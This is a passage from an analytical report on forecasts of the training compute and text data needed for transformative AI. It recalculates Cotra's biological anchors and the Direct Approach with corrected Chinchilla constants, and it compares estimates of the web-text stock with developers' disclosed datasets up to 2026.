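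Cotra counts GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens as about 100 billion subjective seconds, or three tokens a second. At that rate, a data point is about 100 tokens long at the median of the short-horizon anchor, 95,000 tokens (the length of a novel) at the medium horizon, and 95 million at the long horizon. If all the model's experience were text, the three anchors would require about 3 × 10^15, 9 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^22 tokens (own calculation). The commenter compared data points directly with tokens, which understates the requirement unless each token is a full data point.

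With longer horizons, however, most of that experience would not be human-written text. Cotra describes one form of training in which many copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time, and people supply only a tiny part of the data. Such a run would need a great deal of computation and good simulations, but it could go ahead even if the supply of human text ran out.

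This is a problem for the shortage argument, which takes its FLOP figure from forecasts like Cotra's and uses the Chinchilla rule to convert it into tokens. At 3 × 10^34 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the rule gives 3 × 10^17 tokens and a model of 1.6 × 10^16 parameters, about fifty times the size Cotra expects. Cotra's figure is high because each lesson lasts for hours, but the Chinchilla rule converts that extra computation into a bigger model and more text. Applied to Cotra's model size of 3 × 10^14 parameters, the rule gives 6 × 10^15 tokens and about 10^31 FLOP (own calculation), the same as the short-horizon median. A reader who accepts the brain comparison should therefore start from about 10^31 FLOP if they think next-token prediction is enough. They can keep 3 × 10^34 if they think the model needs lessons lasting hours, but then they cannot assume that the missing data are text.

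### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach, a method that does not use the brain as a reference point. It is the source of the Skeptic's 10^35 FLOP. They objected that Cotra's model has many free variables, gives a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, and predicts only human-level AI, with no intermediate milestones that researchers could check.

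The figure assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If nobody can tell a model's work on a task from an expert's, the model must be at least as good at the task as the expert. The reverse does not hold, since a program can play the board game Go better than any person in a style that is obviously not human. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present the result as an upper bound on the computation a task requires.

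Perfect imitation would take infinite computation, because under the Chinchilla law the loss approaches its floor but never reaches it. In practice, the useful measure is how much output a judge has to see before spotting the difference, which Barnett and Besiroglu call the model's k-performance. They give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster could reliably tell from another grandmaster only after 250 moves. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program would pass for a grandmaster in almost any single game and is probably at least as strong as one.

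For language, the first step is to split the loss into two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy, which corresponds to the constant E in the Chinchilla law, is the loss a predictor would have if it gave each possible next token exactly the probability that a person would write it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the additional loss a model has because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It corresponds to the reducible loss, so a scaling law that predicts one also predicts the other.

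The second step relates the divergence to how much text an ideal judge must read to tell the model from a person. The judge knows how likely a person was to write each token and how likely the model was. If a person would write a token with probability 0.30 and the model with probability 0.25, seeing that token multiplies the odds of a human author by 1.2. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this factor over human text, so it is the rate at which evidence builds up. If the divergence halves, the judge has to read twice as much to reach the same confidence.

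Barnett and Besiroglu get the exact amount from a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The judge starts at even odds and reads until 90% sure one way or the other, which means odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The judge stops at the right answer nine times out of ten and at the wrong one otherwise, so the average net evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the expected length:

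tokens an ideal judge needs = 1.76 / KL divergence

The third step accounts for human judges, who miss most of the evidence. A single pixel of slightly the wrong colour could be strong evidence to an ideal judge that a picture was generated, while a person looks for visible flaws. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs a constant multiple of the text an ideal judge needs, and call this multiple the slowdown factor.

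### A worked example

Epoch AI later built the method into an interactive forecast, with writing scientific papers as the transformative task. Its median settings lead to a FLOP figure as follows (own calculation):

1. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the amount of text that should be enough to fool a human judge. The distribution is lognormal, so its median is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(2,000 × 222,000), or about 21,000 tokens. An average scientific paper has about 5,600.
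2. The median slowdown factor is 53.1. An ideal judge would therefore need 21,000 / 53.1, or about 397 tokens.
3. The KL divergence must be no more than 1.76 / 397 = 0.0044 per token, in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.
4. For a compute-optimal run, the Chinchilla law gives a reducible loss of (A/G^α + B × G^β) / (C/6)^c, with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) and c = αβ/(α+β). With the original constants this is 814 / (C/6)^0.155. It falls to 0.0044 when C is about 6 × 10^34 FLOP.

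The compute-optimal run at that point trains a model of 4.3 × 10^15 parameters on 2.3 × 10^18 tokens. Rounding β to 0.28, as in Epoch AI's settings, and following the same steps gives 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP. Both results agree with the Skeptic's 10^35.

The published documents contain two misprints that affect the calculation. Epoch AI lists A as 306 instead of 406, which roughly halves the result. Barnett and Besiroglu leave out the exponent 1/(α+β) in the formula for G. This omission hardly matters with the original constants, but it lowers the token count by about 40% with the corrected ones.

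The target loss is nearly twenty times lower than the 0.08 that the corrected law gives at GPT-4's scale. The method implies that an ideal judge would identify text from a model of GPT-4's scale after about 21 tokens, and a human judge after about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 900 words. Testing that prediction with human judges would be an inexpensive way to check the whole approach.

### The same example with the corrected constants

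Besiroglu and colleagues published their corrected Chinchilla constants in 2024, after this forecast. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss of a compute-optimal run is 1,968 / (C/6)^0.178. This falls to 0.0044 at about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, with a model of 2.1 × 10^15 parameters and 2.3 × 10^16 training tokens (own calculation). That is about 200 times less computation and 100 times less data than the original constants imply.

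The difference comes almost entirely from the exponent, which rises from 0.155 to 0.178. The two versions of the law give similar losses within the range of DeepMind's experiments, but loss falls slightly faster with compute in the corrected version, and the calculation extrapolates this over ten or more orders of magnitude.

The estimate of 580 quadrillion tokens combines two incompatible versions of the scaling law. The 10^35 FLOP comes from the original constants, while the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter agrees with the corrected ones. With Epoch AI's median settings, the original constants alone give 2,300 quadrillion tokens, and the corrected ones alone give 23 quadrillion. The lower figure is better because the original constants came from a faulty fit. It is 25 times smaller than 580 quadrillion but still far larger than any existing dataset.

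Even with the corrected constants, the answer is imprecise because it depends strongly on the other two settings, length and slowdown. The table uses Epoch AI's ranges for both, with length varying between the ends of the 80% interval and the slowdown between the 15th and 85th percentiles. One row uses the length of an average paper. All the results are this report's own calculations.

| Tokens a human judge reads | Slowdown | FLOP, original constants | FLOP, corrected constants | Training tokens, corrected constants |
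|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 53 | 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^13 |
| 5,600 | 53 | 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^14 |
| 21,000 | 53 | 6 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 222,000 | 53 | 2 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^38 | 10^19 |
| 21,000 | 290 | 10^30 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 21,000 | 9.8 | 3 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^18 |

With the corrected constants, the required compute grows as the 5.6th power of the length of text the judge reads, so a text ten times as long multiplies it by about 400,000. The data requirement grows as the 2.7th power, so the same change multiplies it by about 540. The data requirement is therefore about 600 trillion tokens if the judge reads one average paper and 23 quadrillion if the judge reads Epoch AI's 21,000 tokens, and the theory does not determine which length is right.

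The lowest row for length can be ruled out because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 was not transformative. The forecast similarly lowers the probability of values near 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time. Cotra had to do the same with the low end of the biological anchors.

### Objections to the method

Wald's test assumes that observations are independent, as coin tosses are, but each token in a text depends on the tokens before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as a stationary ergodic process, which roughly means that its statistics do not change over time and can all be learned from one long enough sample. For such a process, there is a theorem that the average evidence per token approaches a constant as the text gets longer, so the formula still works. They concede that real language does not fit this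 assumption, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back, but defend it as a useful approximation. The assumption is harder to justify in the worked example, because the theorem is about very long texts and the ideal judge there reads only about 400 tokens.

A related problem is the direction of the divergence. Training loss measures how unlikely human text is under the model. A judge reading the model's own output gathers evidence at a different rate, which depends on how unlikely that output would be from a person. The two rates are nearly equal when the model is close to human in every respect. But a judge can identify a model that occasionally writes something no person would write much sooner than its training loss suggests, so the method would underestimate the computation needed for a good imitation.

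DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla law to internet text, but the forecast applies it to scientific papers. A model's average loss on web text can keep falling because the model gets better at recipes and forum posts, without getting better at science. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law strictly applies only to the model and dataset behind it, and point out that the method works with any scaling law, so researchers could fit a new one to the kind of writing they care about. Doing so would probably make the data problem harder, because a law fitted to scientific writing would require tokens of scientific writing, and there is far less of that than web text.

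Epoch AI took both the text length and the slowdown factor from polls of its own staff. It describes the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective of its parameters, because reliable data on human judges did not exist. The constants of the scaling law are uncertain too, and the forecast gives the exponents α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Raising both by that amount, with A and B unchanged, lowers the original estimate from 6 × 10^34 to about 10^30 FLOP (own calculation). That exaggerates the uncertainty, since a new fit with higher exponents would also change A and B, but it shows that the median is of little use without its range.

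Barnett and Besiroglu reply that these inputs can be measured, unlike Cotra's. They propose an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing them with the ideal judge would give the slowdown factor and show whether it is constant. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggest applying the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where the computation used to reach expert play is known. They had not run any of these tests when they published the method.

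Even if the slowdown factor were known precisely, indistinguishability might not imply competence. A slowdown of 53 means that the judge misses 98% of the available evidence. Some of what the judge misses may be trivial, such as a slight preference for certain words, but some may be an error in a proof or a result that doesn't follow from the data, so a paper can fool the judge and still be bad science. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for stronger judges, with special tools or unlimited time, which would make it much safer to infer competence from imitation. But a stronger judge has a smaller slowdown factor, and at a slowdown of 10 the requirement rises to about 4 × 10^36 FLOP and 2 × 10^18 tokens, even with the corrected constants.

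## Whether the figure is a requirement, an estimate or an upper bound

The claim that transformative AI "takes" 10^35 FLOP can mean three things. If the figure is a requirement, no smaller run will do. If it is a central estimate, the true amount is about as likely to be higher as lower. If it is an upper bound, 10^35 FLOP would be enough with one particular method, but a better method might need much less. The Chinchilla rule assigns such a run 580 quadrillion tokens, which is the least text a developer would need if 10^35 FLOP is a requirement and the most if it is an upper bound.

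Barnett and Besiroglu presented their result as an upper bound, but Patel's Skeptic treats it as a requirement. The shortfall of five orders of magnitude depends on that reading.

### The objection to Patel's wording

A commenter on Patel's essay objected that the Skeptic had the claim almost backwards. The Direct Approach implies that 10^35 FLOP should be enough for a 2023-style model, scaled up with more data and no better algorithms, to write academic papers, not that developers need that much. The commenter expected the true amount to be far smaller, because imitation is a needlessly hard way to learn a task. A student who learned mathematics this way would have to finish other people's half-written proofs against the clock, with no pause for thought and no chance to correct a mistake. Anyone who could do that could certainly prove theorems, but plenty of people can prove theorems without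 being able to do that.

A respondent defended the figure as an estimate and said they had never read it as a minimum. They thought it reasonable for Patel's question of whether models like today's, with algorithms improving at the usual rate, could do science. They also called the figure "pretty made up" and thought it possible, though not very likely, that imitating scientists would take more data than that. The objector then withdrew most of the criticism but still wanted clearer wording. They would still call the figure a soft upper bound, but could accept it as a central estimate if the essay clearly presented it as one.

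The figure could also be too low. Another reply pointed out that the scaling law behind it describes internet text, and that scientific reasoning may be harder to predict. It also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. The bound also assumes that a model that passes for a scientist over some length of text is as good as a scientist, but a research project involves much more work than its final paper contains. If the judge has to read ten times as much, the requirement rises by five or six orders of magnitude.

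People who argue for a lower figure accept that imitation would be enough but deny that it is necessary, while those who argue for a higher one question whether imitation at that length would be enough. The objector thought the case for a lower figure was much stronger, and developments since 2023 support that judgement, at least for writing papers.

### How far the forecasters lowered it

Epoch AI also calls the result a soft upper bound because, as the commenter argued, somebody may find a more efficient way to automate good reasoning than training a large model to emulate people. It doubts that the bound is more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models trained on next-token prediction remain the dominant approach.

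At the end of July 2023 it built this into its forecast. The program takes each possible requirement, measures how many orders of magnitude it lies above 10^25 FLOP, and keeps five-sevenths of that distance. The Skeptic's 10^35 is ten orders of magnitude above 10^25, so the calculation is

25 + 10 × 5/7 = 32.1

and the figure becomes about 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP. The median of the Direct Approach, 6 × 10^34, falls to about 10^32. Patel's essay appeared more than four months after this change and still uses the unscaled number.

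The five-sevenths adjustment seems to be a judgement, since no measurement shows how loose the bound is. It is separate from the correction to the Chinchilla constants, which fixes a faulty fit and is unrelated to whether imitation is necessary. Applying both adjustments gives a median of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP (own calculation), more than four and a half orders of magnitude below the Skeptic's figure.

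Barnett arrived at a similar number without the formula. In 2023 a critic complained that Barnett's forecasts treated an upper bound as a best guess, and suggested that the likeliest requirement was about four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, or 10^29 FLOP. Barnett replied that 10^35 was never a personal estimate. Barnett's distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If that distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the requirement has about a one in six chance of exceeding 10^35 FLOP and the same chance of being below 10^29 (own calculation).

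At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP would use about 22 quadrillion tokens, 27 times fewer than the 580 quadrillion for 10^35 FLOP. This conversion is less reliable than the one for 10^35 FLOP. The forecasters lowered the figure because something other than plain imitation might work, and the Chinchilla rule covers only next-token prediction.

### Effective and physical FLOP

All of these figures are in effective FLOP, the number of operations that the same result would have taken with the algorithms of a fixed year, which is 2023 in Epoch AI's forecast. Physical FLOP are the operations that the chips carry out. If researchers find a way to reach a given performance with a third of the computation, each physical operation counts as three effective ones.

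The Skeptic's comparison of 10^35 with GPT-4 was fair in 2023, since both reflected that year's algorithms, but comparisons with later models need an adjustment for algorithmic progress. Cotra's biological anchors used the algorithms of 2020 and allowed for too little improvement. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper about image classifiers, which found that matching AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, about 1.3-fold a year, because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that no model could yet do.

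Astral Codex Ten's retrospective compares Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI, which put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra's assumptions implied. The retrospective attributes the difference to AlexNet's performance having become an easy target, on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Measured rates of progress differ by up to tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

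Over ten years, algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold a year amounts to a factor of 14, and threefold a year to a factor of 59,000. At the threefold rate, progress from 2023 to 2026 amounts to a factor of 27, so a developer in 2026 would need about 3.7 × 10^33 physical FLOP to match a run of 10^35 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Two years of progress at that rate would make Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP equivalent to about 4.5 × 10^27 in 2023 terms, shrinking the gap to 10^35 from a factor of 200 million to about 22 million (own calculations).

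The two forecasts agree less than they appear to. Cotra's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is close to the Direct Approach's 6 × 10^34, but the first assumes 2020 algorithms and the second assumes 2023 algorithms. With 2023 algorithms, Cotra's median would be about 10^33, roughly a fiftieth of the Direct Approach's figure (own calculation).

Nobody knows how long algorithmic progress can continue at a threefold rate. Epoch AI polled its staff to set a ceiling on that progress in its forecast. The median ceiling is about five orders of magnitude beyond the 2023 level (own calculation from the forecast's published settings). Even so, the forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

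### Which improvements save text

Putting 3.7 × 10^33 FLOP into the Chinchilla formula gives a smaller data requirement, but this calculation is valid only for some kinds of improvement.

If engineers find a way to train on the same text with 27 times fewer operations per token, the run needs 27 times less compute but the same amount of text. A better training method could instead let the model learn as much from one token as it previously did from 27. The run would then also need 27 times less compute, but because the model processes 27 times less text. The table starts from 10^35 FLOP and 580 quadrillion tokens and applies a 27-fold gain in three ways (own calculation).

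| Source of the gain | Physical FLOP | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper processing of each token | 3.7 × 10^33 | 5.8 × 10^17 |
| Both in equal measure | 3.7 × 10^33 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| More learning from each token | 3.7 × 10^33 | 2.1 × 10^16 |

The Chinchilla formula gives the middle row for the lower FLOP figure, so a reader who uses it implicitly assumes an equal split.

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest example of processing tokens with less compute. NVIDIA, the chip maker, cites DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates from published experiments that a model with eight times as many total as active parameters needs a third of the training compute of an ordinary model to reach the same loss. The best number of tokens per active parameter triples.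 The model therefore needs as many tokens as an ordinary model, because tripling the ratio r and dividing the compute C by three leaves D = √(rC/6) unchanged (own calculation). With 30 times as many total as active parameters, the model needs a sixth of the compute but still the same amount of text.

Other gains are harder to classify. A better optimiser or a better selection of text may let a model reach the same loss after fewer tokens, but researchers often cannot identify the cause of a gain. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that DeepMind's Gopher models matched the scores of two later model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test with about ten times less compute. The Gopher paper describes no technique that obviously explains the difference. We therefore cannot derive a rate of saving on text from the overall threefold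 rate. We can safely conclude only that after three years the data requirement is somewhere between unchanged and 27 times smaller.

### The requirement reading in 2026

If 10^35 FLOP were the minimum for training an AI that can write a scientific paper, models trained on far less should not be able to do research. By 2026 this can be tested.

Grok 4's training run is still the largest for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. Newer models are probably larger. Nesov puts the largest of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and thinks it is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Another forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, also describes Mythos as one of the first models big enough to make full use of 10^27 FLOP. These are outsiders' inferences, mostly from the chips that companies own. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores,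 so those estimates can't be used to test whether ability depends on compute. Even a tenfold error in the compute figures would not change the conclusion here.

With a 27-fold algorithmic gain, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023 terms. That is six and a half orders of magnitude below the Skeptic's figure and three and a half below Barnett's central estimate (own calculation).

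The models are nonetheless doing research. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when one began to produce what the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, calls groundbreaking results, solving one after another of the questions that mathematicians at the company had long thought about. The evaluation group METR reported the same month that public models succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

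The figure can still be defended as a requirement, but only by definition. Effective FLOP measure how much compute a result would have needed with older algorithms, so a defender could insist that today's models must amount to 10^35 FLOP in 2023 terms, because they do what 10^35 was supposed to make possible. Algorithms would then have improved more than 400-fold a year since 2023 (own calculation), while the measured rate is about threefold a year. It is much simpler to conclude that the figure was never a minimum.

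The objector in Patel's comments had also given the right reason, which is that the models improved at research largely by a route that the Direct Approach leaves out. The approach predicts ability from pretraining loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raises ability drastically without lowering that loss. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's base models (models before post-training) hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, because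 OpenAI got better returns from scaling up post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning.

Pretraining has mattered again since then. OpenAI's loss on unpublished code from its own codebase fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year in the years before. The test set is small, and a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort comparisons with the oldest models. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research.

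These measurements are the closest thing to a check on the assumption that a given loss corresponds to a given ability, and they suggest that nobody can yet predict which loss brings which ability. OpenAI writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that mathematical research would emerge near 0.76. It expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be or how low the loss can go. The loss has fallen by 0.15 since GPT-4, almost twice the 0.08 that the corrected Chinchilla law gives for all the reducible loss at GPT-4's scale. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is for code and the other for web text. Still, a forecast cannot be relied on if it depends on the distance to the lowest possible loss to within 0.0044 and nobody knows what that lowest loss is.

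### What the paper-writing yardstick leaves open

The Skeptic's standard was an AI "reliable and smart enough" to write a scientific paper. By 2026, AI was smart enough by this standard, at least in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a quarter of the mathematics preprints of August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These papers have human authors, and the figures may understate AI use because some authors may not report it.

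Reliability is less certain. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The contrast with mathematics is consistent with how easily each kind of work can be checked. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer or another mathematician can check it, so a model that fails nine times out of ten can still be very useful. Office work can seldom be checked this way.

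Nobody has shown that a model meets the Direct Approach's own condition, which is to write a whole manuscript that a careful judge could not tell from a person's. The same list from Epoch AI includes a small test of this kind for pictures. American adults recognised AI-generated images from early models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Image generators have nearly passed a short imitation test, but an employer can learn little from that about whether they can replace an illustrator, who also has to understand a brief and make revisions.

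The Skeptic chose the yardstick with AI research in mind. Models now do a good deal of that research but have not taken it over. Astral Codex Ten cites a guess by the forecasting group AI Futures that serious self-improvement would need models that can handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months, well beyond 27 hours. The change that defines transformative AI also extends beyond research to the physical economy. In 2023 Barnett added about four years to a forecast to allow for slow progress in robotics.

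None of this gives a new value for the compute that transformative AI takes. John Crox, the analyst whose figures the retrospective uses, put the faster growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030 for human-level AI. His calculation kept that model's compute requirement, which remains untested. The 2026 training runs are some evidence against the lowest estimates. Epoch AI's reason for lowering the odds of a requirement near 10^25 FLOP now applies up to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023 terms, though more weakly than before, since the newest models have had only months to show their effects.

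## How much data developers have

An error in the estimated supply of text changes the data gap more than an equal error in the FLOP figure. The supply is also easier to check, because researchers can count web pages and many developers publish the size of their datasets. But these counts measure different things, and arguments about a shortage often compare one kind with another. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

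- Tokens processed are what a model reads during pretraining, including every repeat of the same text. The largest totals that developers have disclosed are a few tens of trillions.
- The raw stock is all the text in some place, such as the web, before anyone removes copies and junk. For the pages in Google's index it is about 510 trillion tokens.
- The effective data stock is the text good enough to train on, scaled up because a model can usefully read it several times. The central estimate is about 300 trillion tokens.
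- Text out of reach includes private messages, email, posts on closed platforms, and works whose owners refuse permission. There is probably more of it than there is text on the indexed web, but developers cannot lawfully or practically collect most of it.

### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues published their first estimate of the stock in 2022 and replaced it in 2024. The newer estimate has five steps:

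1. They estimated the number of pages in Google's search index. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages, searched for each one, and scaled up from the number of results. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median over the 100 words was 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
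2. They multiplied this by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, the average in Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. An English letter takes up one byte.
3. They divided by four, because a token is about four bytes long. The middle values give 250 billion × 7,000 / 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation over the full ranges, which extend further upwards than downwards, and that probably explains the difference.
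4. They kept 10% to 40% of the text, the share that they thought developers could use without making the model much worse.
5. They allowed for repeated passes. Published experiments suggested that repetition could be worth 3 to 15 times as much data, and they lowered the top of that range to 5 because higher gains would take an impractical number of passes.

With the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), the last two steps give 510 × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion effective tokens (own calculation). This is the paper's figure for 2028, when, by its projection, a single training run would use the whole stock. Epoch AI's summary of the paper allows a 2- to 5-fold gain from repetition and puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Both figures correspond to about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

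The 10% to 40% range comes from a few experiments with filtered web text. In one of them, standard filters cut a sample of Common Crawl to a fifth of its size, and training on the better half of what remained produced the best model. Adding the other half was no better than training on the better half again.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated other stocks in the same unit. All the figures below are raw, before any filtering.

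| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages in Google's index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Closed platforms alone | about 760 | |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 | |
| One year of email | about 625 | |
| Images | 300 | |
| Video | 1,350 | |

The Common Crawl figure comes from the same method, applied to the archive's about 75 billion different web addresses. For the whole-web figure, Villalobos and colleagues instead use statistics from large online platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scale that amount by the number of internet users in each earlier year and add up the years.

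The count of Google's pages could be too high or too low. Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results as the data service the researchers used. But about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while one survey puts the English share of the whole web at 20%. If the survey is right and the sample favours English, the true total could be up to 2.25 times larger. Neither correction would move the estimate outside its interval.

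### A check against one developer's filtering

In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection reported how much web text remained after each stage of its filtering. Reflection began with 245 billion pages from commercial crawls and Common Crawl.

| Stage | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages | 245 billion pages |
| After removing exact copies | 97 billion documents |
| English and technical text in those documents | 111 trillion tokens |
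| After removing near-copies | 52.7 trillion tokens |
| After rules that catch obvious junk | 19.5 trillion tokens |
| After a program that scores quality | 9.7 trillion tokens |

Reflection removed near-copies, which made up more than half of its text, and then kept 18% of the rest. That is close to the middle of the 10% to 40% range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Their range applies to text without duplicates, but the count of Google's pages may include many near-copies at different addresses. If near-copies make up the same share of Google's index as they did of Reflection's collection, the effective stock falls from 300 trillion tokens to about 140 trillion (own calculation). The correction may be smaller, because Google doesn't index every page it finds.

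Reflection's yield gives a similar answer. It got about 11.4 trillion usable tokens from 97 billion documents, including 1.7 trillion from non-English text, which it processed separately. At that rate, 250 billion pages would produce 29 trillion tokens. A 2- to 5-fold gain from repetition raises this to between 60 trillion and 150 trillion effective tokens (own calculation), around the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

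What counts as usable text depends on the filters and the size of the model, so a count of usable text isn't necessarily the better estimate. Reflection found that a widely used set of filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming text it kept, because such pages do not look like ordinary prose. It also ranked its English web text in twenty tiers of quality and tested how many to keep. The smallest test models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six, so Reflection kept nine for the full-sized run. A much larger model might do well with text that Reflection rejected.

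Other developers have also found more text by looking harder. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes a classifier that finds pages with factual knowledge in web text that other filters had rated mediocre. New copies of the main code-sharing sites and a larger set of pages about programming gave the developer 28% more distinct code. Overall, the evidence suggests an effective stock of 100 trillion to 300 trillion tokens for a developer that could gather the whole indexed web, and less for one that has to rely on public archives and bought crawls.

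### Why the first estimate was ten trillion

The 2022 version of the paper estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that good training data had to be a roughly even mix of web pages and carefully chosen material, such as books and scientific papers. This kept the estimate low because carefully chosen material is scarce.

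Two findings in 2023 raised the estimate. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text alone could train better models than the chosen collections, which made the stock of high-quality text five times larger, according to Epoch AI's summary. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can read the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5. Multiplying the earlier estimate by both factors gives 100 trillion to 250 trillion tokens (own calculation), somewhat below the published 300 trillion but inside its interval.

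Patel's Skeptic claims a 100,000-fold shortfall, which implies a supply of 6 to 10 trillion tokens, and expected good text to run out in 2024. Both numbers match the 2022 version of the estimate, which was still current when Patel wrote. A later version raised the supply estimate about thirtyfold.

### The forecast of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032

Villalobos and colleagues also forecast that developers would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They count the stock as exhausted when a single training run uses a dataset as large as the whole effective stock. Later models could reuse that text but could not train on more of it.

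The forecast gives equal weight to two projections. One starts at about 10 trillion tokens and extends the 2.4-fold annual growth in the datasets of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The other converts projected training compute to tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The researchers also assume that the web grows by no more than 10% a year, but this has little effect on the forecast date. Even 20% growth would add only 0.4 orders of magnitude over ten years, about as much as demand for data had been growing each year.

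The assumed ratio of tokens to parameters has a larger effect, because many developers train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the data runs out about a year earlier, at around 6 × 10^27 FLOP. With a hundred times as many, Epoch AI calculated that it would run out in 2025.

No model report from 2025 or 2026 shows a run of that size. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens and its smaller one on 32 trillion, about a tenth of the central estimate of the stock. That is growth of about 1.5-fold a year from Llama 3 to the larger DeepSeek model. Disclosed runs would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2032 at that pace, or around the end of 2028 at the forecast's pace of 2.4-fold a year (own calculations).

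The largest runs are probably not among the disclosed ones. Nesov estimates the biggest training run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough to train on 66 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or 114 trillion at the ratio that suits some mixture-of-experts models, which is three times as high (own calculation). If the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, such a run uses between a fifth and two fifths of it. If the stock is nearer 100 trillion, the run uses most or all of it, and the early end of the forecast was about right.

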